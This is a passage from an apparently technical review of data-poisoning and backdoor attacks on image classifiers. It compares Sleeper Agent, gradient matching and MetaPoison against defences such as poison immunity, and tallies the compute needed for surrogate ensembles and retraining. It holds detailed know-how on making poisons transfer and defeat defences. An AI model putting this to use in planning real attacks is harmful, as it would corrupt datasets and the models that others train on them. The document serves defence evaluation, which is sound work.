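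Poison immunity is the only defence with entries in both upper cells. Yang and colleagues tested it with the ready-made benchmark poisons over 40 epochs, and all 100 attacks failed. The adapted attacks also failed, although the perturbation bound was twice as large and the undefended success rate much higher. The estimate of $s_1$ is therefore zero, and the whole 90-point reduction remains. With both rates at zero, the results can't show whether adapting made the attack stronger. Repeating the test with weaker defence settings that let some attacks through would be more informative.

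*Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (2022) proposes a defence in which the defender adds noise to the training images and optimizes part of that noise on a network. It reports that noise computed on one architecture can also protect others. This result does not fill the lower cells, which require poisons crafted on an architecture other than the victim's, because the mismatch here is between the defender's network and the victim.

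Mixed ensembles trained without the defence recovered part of the attack success lost on undefended victims with unseen architectures. It is unknown whether mixing architectures also helps when the victim is defended. The most useful missing experiment may be to craft poisons on a mixed ensemble that excludes the victim's architecture, with every surrogate trained using the defence.

### Real attackers are mismatched too

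A defender may object, with some justification, that adapted attacks are unrealistic because a real attacker wouldn't know the architecture or the defence. The attacker has to release the poisons before the victim trains, and the victim can choose a defence that didn't exist when the poisons were crafted. Yang and colleagues tested nearly this situation, using poisons from 2020 against a defence from 2022. The poisons' low success rates are relevant to anyone worried about poisons already in a scraped dataset.

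But this supports a narrower claim than "the defence works". A test with matched architecture and poisons not adapted to the defence shows that the defence stops existing poisons of that kind. If both architecture and defence are mismatched, the test estimates what a poorly informed attacker would achieve, and only the reduction from the undefended rate on the same architecture can be attributed to the defence. Showing that the defence holds up once attackers know about it requires surrogates that match the victim in both respects. Testing defended surrogates with a different architecture would show how much keeping the architecture secret still protects a victim whose defence is public.

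An attacker who doesn't know which defence a victim uses could train an ensemble of surrogates with several published defences, which often come with code, just as mixed ensembles cover several architectures. No test here shows how well this would work, and poisons made to overcome many defences might be weak against each of them. Still, keeping a defence secret protects a developer only until an attacker guesses it.

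Geiping and colleagues argue that a fully informed attacker is close to the worst case, and that hiding information can only help the defender. This is true of an ideal attacker, who could ignore the extra information, but actual attacks only approximate the ideal. For example, simulating poison immunity during crafting made the attack weaker. An evaluation meant to estimate the worst case should therefore try several crafting methods and report the highest success rate.

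## How much computation does it take to close the gap?

On CIFAR-10, with five times the training that one clean surrogate needs, Sleeper Agent comes close to its best published success rate against a victim with the same architecture. Quadrupling that training adds only 3 percentage points, well within the noise. Against unseen architectures, training several different networks once each worked better than retraining a single network and took slightly less computation. These figures date from 2021. Researchers report the computation for other attacks in GPU-hours, GPU-days or forward and backward passes. Because these units differ and hardware has become much faster since, training epochs are a better common unit.

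Epochs are still an imperfect unit. An epoch takes less arithmetic on a compact network such as MobileNet-V2 than on ResNet-18, and counting only surrogate training leaves out the crafting steps. With a budget of 1%, gradient matching takes 250 steps on 500 poisons. If every step uses all the poisons, it processes 125,000 images, the equivalent of 2.5 epochs. Each step also takes more work than a training step, because the attacker differentiates twice. Geiping and colleagues put crafting at about one epoch. By either estimate, one crafting run takes much less computation than the 40 epochs of training a surrogate.

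### Sleeper Agent on a matching architecture

Souri and colleagues train each CIFAR-10 surrogate for 40 epochs and spend another 40 on every retraining. With $S$ surrogates and a retraining factor of $T$, the attacker therefore needs

$$C=40\times S\times(T+1)$$

epochs. Two surrogates with four retrainings each cost 40 × 2 × 5 = 400 epochs. For comparison, the victim trains for 80.

The table shows this computation alongside success on ResNet-18 victims, with ResNet-18 surrogates, a budget of 1% and a bound of 16. The fourth column gives the computation used for retraining, which is $40\times S\times T$.

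| Surrogates (S) | Retraining factor (T) | Total epochs | Epochs of retraining | Attack success (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 63.49% (± 6.13) |
| 2 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 64.70% (± 5.65) |
| 1 | 2 | 120 | 80 | 70.66% (± 6.66) |
| 4 | 0 | 160 | 0 | 74.81% (± 4.10) |
| 1 | 4 | 200 | 160 | 85.27% (± 5.90) |
| 1 | 8 | 360 | 320 | 86.48% (± 6.26) |
| 2 | 4 | 400 | 320 | 87.40% (± 6.23) |
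| 4 | 4 | 800 | 640 | 88.45% (± 6.00) |

(If the experiments followed the printed algorithm exactly, T = 2 would mean three retrainings and T = 8 would mean nine, so those two rows would cost 160 and 400 epochs.)

Going from 40 to 200 epochs raises success by 22 points, or about 1.4 points for every 10 epochs. Going from 200 to 800 raises it by 3 points, or about 0.05 points for every 10 epochs. The first gain is two and a half times its standard error. The second has a standard error of more than 8 points, so the data are compatible with no gain or with a rise to nearly 100%. Returns clearly diminish, but the table can't show whether they reach zero.

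In a related test with random patches, Souri and colleagues averaged over 24 crafting and training runs and got a standard error of 5.80 points, similar to those above. For a 3-point difference to be twice its standard error, they would need roughly 30 times as many runs, or about 700 for each setting. Using the same pairs of classes in both settings would reduce that number, though it is hard to know by how much.

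The flattening may also reflect how little room is left above 85%. With a bound of 8, the 200-epoch attack succeeded only 37.32% (± 8.33) of the time, which leaves far more room for extra surrogates or retraining to help. The published ablations vary S and T only at a bound of 16, so an evaluator testing a defence at a bound of 8 shouldn't assume 200 epochs are enough.

### One attack or many

For a single attack, four clean surrogates take nearly the same computation as one retrained surrogate, 160 epochs compared with 200. Over many attacks, clean surrogates take less, because they don't depend on the trigger, the target or the classes, and the attacker can train them once and reuse them every time. A retrained surrogate has learned from one particular set of poisons, so it is of little use for the next attack.

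For 24 attacks, four clean surrogates still need only 160 epochs of training in total. One surrogate with T = 4 needs 40 epochs for the first training and 24 × 160 for the retraining, or 3,880 epochs. That is about 24 times as much computation for a gain of 10 points, which is only one and a half times its standard error. An attacker with one goal may reasonably prefer retraining, but an evaluator with a long list of test cases might do better to start with clean ensembles and retrain only for a subset, to check how much weaker the attack is without retraining.

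### What retraining is worth in pixels and poisons

An attacker can also raise success without extra computation, by making larger changes or altering more images. Souri and colleagues ran the 200-epoch attack with smaller bounds and budgets, so the benefit of retraining can be expressed as an equivalent increase in either one.

With a bound of 12, the retrained attack succeeded 63.31% (± 8.84) of the time, almost exactly the rate of the attack without retraining at a bound of 16. So 160 epochs of retraining roughly made up for lowering the bound by 4 pixel values. Retraining also more than made up for halving the number of poisons, since the retrained attack reached 72.48% (± 5.24) with 250 poisons, while the attack without retraining reached 63.49% with 500. With only 50 poisons, however, the retrained attack's success rate fell to 24.71% (± 4.10).

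A difference of 4 in the bound can change the undefended success rate as much as a fivefold difference in surrogate training. When two papers report different results for the same defence, an evaluator therefore needs to know the bound and the amount of surrogate training in each before attributing a low success rate to the defence.

### Retraining or diversity for unseen architectures

Against unseen victims, the attack that used less computation also succeeded more often. One ResNet-18 with T = 4 takes 200 epochs, and its poisons succeeded 29.10% of the time on MobileNet-V2 and 31.96% on VGG11. Four clean surrogates from the two architectures other than the victim's take about 160 epochs, and their poisons succeeded 42.40% and 55.28% of the time. These mixed ensembles probably took even less computation than the same number of ResNet-18 epochs would, because both included networks lighter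 than ResNet-18.

The choice of architectures in the ensemble may matter too. An ensemble of two MobileNet-V2 and two ResNet-34 networks, again with 160 epochs, reached 46.48% on VGG11. That is 9 points below the ensemble that used ResNet-18 instead of ResNet-34, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The targeted attacks of Geiping and colleagues show the same pattern. Against VGG11 victims, training extra copies of ResNet-18 for 120 more epochs did not help, but training for a total of 240 epochs across a mixed ensemble that included VGG11 raised success to 35%.

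This suggests that mixing surrogate architectures is a better use of computation than retraining when the victim's architecture is unknown. But the two Sleeper Agent settings differ in the number of surrogates as well as in architectures and retraining, so the comparison is not controlled. The missing combination, a mixed ensemble of four with T = 4, would take 800 epochs.

A fairer test would keep the total computation constant and divide it in different ways. With 240 epochs, an evaluator could train six networks without retraining, three with one retraining each, two with two retrainings each, or one with five. If none of the networks shared the victim's architecture, the results would show which division produces the poisons that transfer best. Each division would need enough runs to detect differences of around 10 points.

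*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) also uses an ensemble to prepare for an unknown training process, optimizing a trigger on several simulated fine-tuned networks. The attacker distributes a tampered pretrained network instead of poisoned data, so the results don't update the 2021 figures.

### Counting the cost of MetaPoison

MetaPoison, from 2020, needs far more computation than any version of Sleeper Agent in the table. In each round, every surrogate goes through two look-ahead steps and one ordinary training step on clean data. These appear as single steps in the algorithm, but Huang and colleagues explain that in practice they repeat them batch by batch over the whole dataset, so each step takes about one epoch.

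Geiping and colleagues multiply the three steps by 2, because the attacker also has to work backward through the look-ahead, and then by 60 rounds and 24 surrogates:

$$3\times2\times60\times24=8{,}640$$

They then add the epochs that the staggered surrogates need before crafting starts, which run from 0 for the first surrogate to 23 for the last. They give this sum as 253 and the total as 8,893 epochs. However, 253 is the sum from 0 to 22. The sum from 0 to 23 is 276, so the total should be 8,916, a difference of only 0.3%.

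The factor of 2 makes a larger difference. The attacker works backward only through the two look-ahead steps, not through the ordinary training step, so it seems more accurate to double only those two:

$$(2\times2+1)\times60\times24+276=7{,}476$$

Huang and colleagues count 2 × 2 × 60 × 24 = 5,760 forward and backward passes per poison, excluding pretraining and the ordinary training step. They note that this is fewer than the 12,000 passes reported for the original feature collision attack. Even the lowest of these counts is 144 times the computation needed for one 40-epoch surrogate, yet gradient matching on a single surrogate succeeded more than twice as often in a direct comparison.

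Crafting 500 poisons with MetaPoison took about 6 GPU-hours on CIFAR-10, or 5 with stored surrogate checkpoints. Pretraining therefore took about a sixth of the time, though it accounts for only 3% or 4% of the epochs. The hours are rounded and the surrogates were small six-layer networks, but the mismatch shows that epoch counts are only a rough guide to time.

### The cost on ImageNet

Geiping and colleagues estimate from their epoch count that MetaPoison would need over 500 GPU-days to poison ImageNet for a ResNet-18. Gradient matching took less than four GPU-hours. The ratio is at least 3,000 to 1, but the 500 GPU-days are an extrapolation that includes all surrogate training. The four GPU-hours cover only crafting, because the attacker downloaded an already trained surrogate.

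The ratio can also be estimated for an attacker who has to train the surrogate. If 8,893 epochs take 500 GPU-days, or 12,000 hours, one ImageNet epoch takes about 1.35 hours. Training a surrogate for 40 epochs would then take 54 hours, and the whole attack about 58. MetaPoison would still need roughly 200 times as much computation, which is close to the ratio on CIFAR-10. The rest of the 3,000-fold difference comes from downloading the surrogate instead of training it.

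Retraining removes much of this advantage. Souri and colleagues also start from a downloaded ImageNet network, but each retraining takes 80 epochs, so two retrainings (T = 2) take 160. At 1.35 hours per epoch, that would be about 216 GPU-hours, or nine GPU-days. They used newer GPUs, so the actual time was probably shorter. With retraining, success rose from 22% to 44%.

Other changes to the ImageNet attack require no extra training. With T = 2 and a patch 25 pixels wide, raising the bound from 16 to 24 increased success from 38% to 52%. At a bound of 16, widening the patch from 30 to 45 pixels increased success from 44% to 50.5%. Most of these rates have no standard errors, so it is unclear whether the second increase is real.

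### Augmentation, restarts and crafting steps

The methods that improve transfer with the least computation change how the poisons are crafted, not the surrogate. The clearest example is applying random crops and flips during crafting, which Geiping and colleagues found could replace an ensemble of eight surrogates without increasing the computation. At 40 epochs per surrogate, training one instead of eight saves 280 epochs.

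Restarts also need no new surrogates. Geiping and colleagues run the crafting eight times by default and report that adding restarts improves success even with a single surrogate. Eight restarts process 1,000,000 poison images, as many images as 20 epochs of training. That computation is no longer negligible next to training a surrogate for 40 epochs, and it grows in proportion to the number of surrogates.

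Each further restart is less likely to help. If the final losses behave like independent draws from one distribution, the second restart has a one in two chance of giving the lowest loss so far, but the eighth has only a one in eight chance. The attacker also keeps the poisons with the lowest alignment loss on the surrogate, and these may exploit a peculiarity of that surrogate, so restarts alone don't solve the problem of transfer. This may be why larger ensembles benefited from more restarts, since their average loss is harder to minimize and better predicts success on a new network.

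Using fewer crafting steps is a poor way to save computation. When Geiping and colleagues used 50 steps instead of 250, success fell from 91.25% (± 6.14) to 40.00% (± 10.87), a drop of about four times its standard error. With eight restarts, the shorter procedure processes about 16 fewer epochs' worth of images, less than half the computation needed to train one surrogate. An evaluator should therefore check that nobody has shortened the crafting to save time before concluding that a defence stops an attack.

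The weight perturbation of He and colleagues also adds little computation. Even if the attacker retrains and has to repeat the calculation for each new set of weights, it takes very little time compared with 40 epochs of training.

### Cheaper surrogates

Evaluators can avoid training surrogates by using publicly available pretrained networks. In 2020, Geiping and colleagues left ensembles out of their ImageNet experiments to keep the attack practical, since training several ImageNet networks would take a lot of computation. But public collections include many architectures, so an evaluator could download a mixed ensemble and spend computation only on crafting the poisons. If crafting time grows in proportion to the number of networks, using four would take less than 16 GPU-hours on the same hardware. Like any clean surrogate, these networks have not been trained on the poisons, and they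 usually have not been trained with the defence that the evaluator wants to test.

Where no suitable network exists, an attacker can train one on less data than the victim used. *Clean Image May be Dangerous* (2025) uses gradient matching to attack deep hashing, in which a network turns images into short codes so that a search system can find similar ones. The victim trained on 130,000 images for ten epochs, which took about 20 minutes on one GPU. Training a surrogate on a tenth as many images took about 80 seconds, and the paper reports that this surrogate was effective enough for the attack. Crafting took another 60 seconds, over 40% of the total, so counting only surrogate epochs would miss much of the computation.

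That result is for image search, so it doesn't show that a tenth of the data is enough to poison a classifier. The closest evidence for classifiers is the small ImageNet test, in which poisons crafted on surrogates trained on a random half of the data succeeded in four of five runs.

Using a smaller surrogate network also saves computation. However, Gubri (2023), in *What Matters in Model Training to Transfer Adversarial Examples*, found across five families of architectures that evasion attacks on trained networks transferred best when the surrogate and target were similar in size. If the same is true of poisons, a small surrogate would widen the gap.

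### Many surrogates from one training run

The same thesis studies how to get many surrogates without training each one separately. Gubri treats the target's unknown weights as random, much as MetaPoison averages over possible victims. Independently trained networks are good samples of those weights, but each needs a full training run. One alternative is to raise and lower the learning rate repeatedly during a single run. Each cycle moves the network to a new region of weight space, then collects several sets of weights there, with noise added to the gradients to vary them.

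On ImageNet, this cut the computation for surrogate training by almost 80%, from 11.6 to 2.4 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion arithmetic operations). A second method starts from a pretrained network and trains it for a few more epochs at a constant, high learning rate, saving weights along the way. The high learning rate makes the surrogates less accurate on ordinary images, but attacks crafted on them transfer better, so accuracy is an unreliable guide to choosing a surrogate.

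This evidence all comes from test-time attacks. An altered test image has to fool a network whose weights no longer change, whereas a poison has to influence the weights throughout training. Weights collected near the end of training may be too similar to represent the earlier stages. The closest result for poisoning is the 2022 checkpoint experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which 120 epochs of training did nearly as well as 3,600, but that attack altered every training image. Testing gradient matching on weights collected near the end of training would take little computation, since it needs only one ordinary training run and perhaps a few more epochs.

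### The cost of surrogates trained with a defence

Training a surrogate to imitate a defended victim includes running the defence, so the computation depends on which defence the victim uses. Mixup adds almost none. A filter roughly doubles the computation, because it requires training a second network. Poison immunity, the 2021 defence that trains the network on poisons it crafts during training, needs more. For gradient matching, it takes five crafting steps per batch on about 75% of the images. Even if each of these steps took no more computation than ordinary training, an epoch would take 1 + 5 × 0.75 = 4.75 times as much as usual, and a 40-epoch surrogate would take as much as 190 ordinary epochs.

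Training four such surrogates with architectures other than the victim's would take about 760 epochs, less than a tenth of the published count for one MetaPoison attack. Because they train on clean data, the same four networks could be reused for every target. This is enough to run the missing experiment on mixed, defended surrogates.

The victims would take far more computation than the surrogates. The protocol of Geiping and colleagues uses ten cases with eight victims each, and training these 80 victims with this defence for 40 epochs would take about as much computation as 15,200 ordinary epochs. Crafting for the ten cases, with four surrogates and eight restarts, would process as many images as another 800 epochs. Surrogates and crafting together would therefore add about a tenth to the computation for the defended victims, or somewhat more because crafting differentiates twice. An evaluator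 with enough computation to train the victims usually has enough to adapt the surrogates too.
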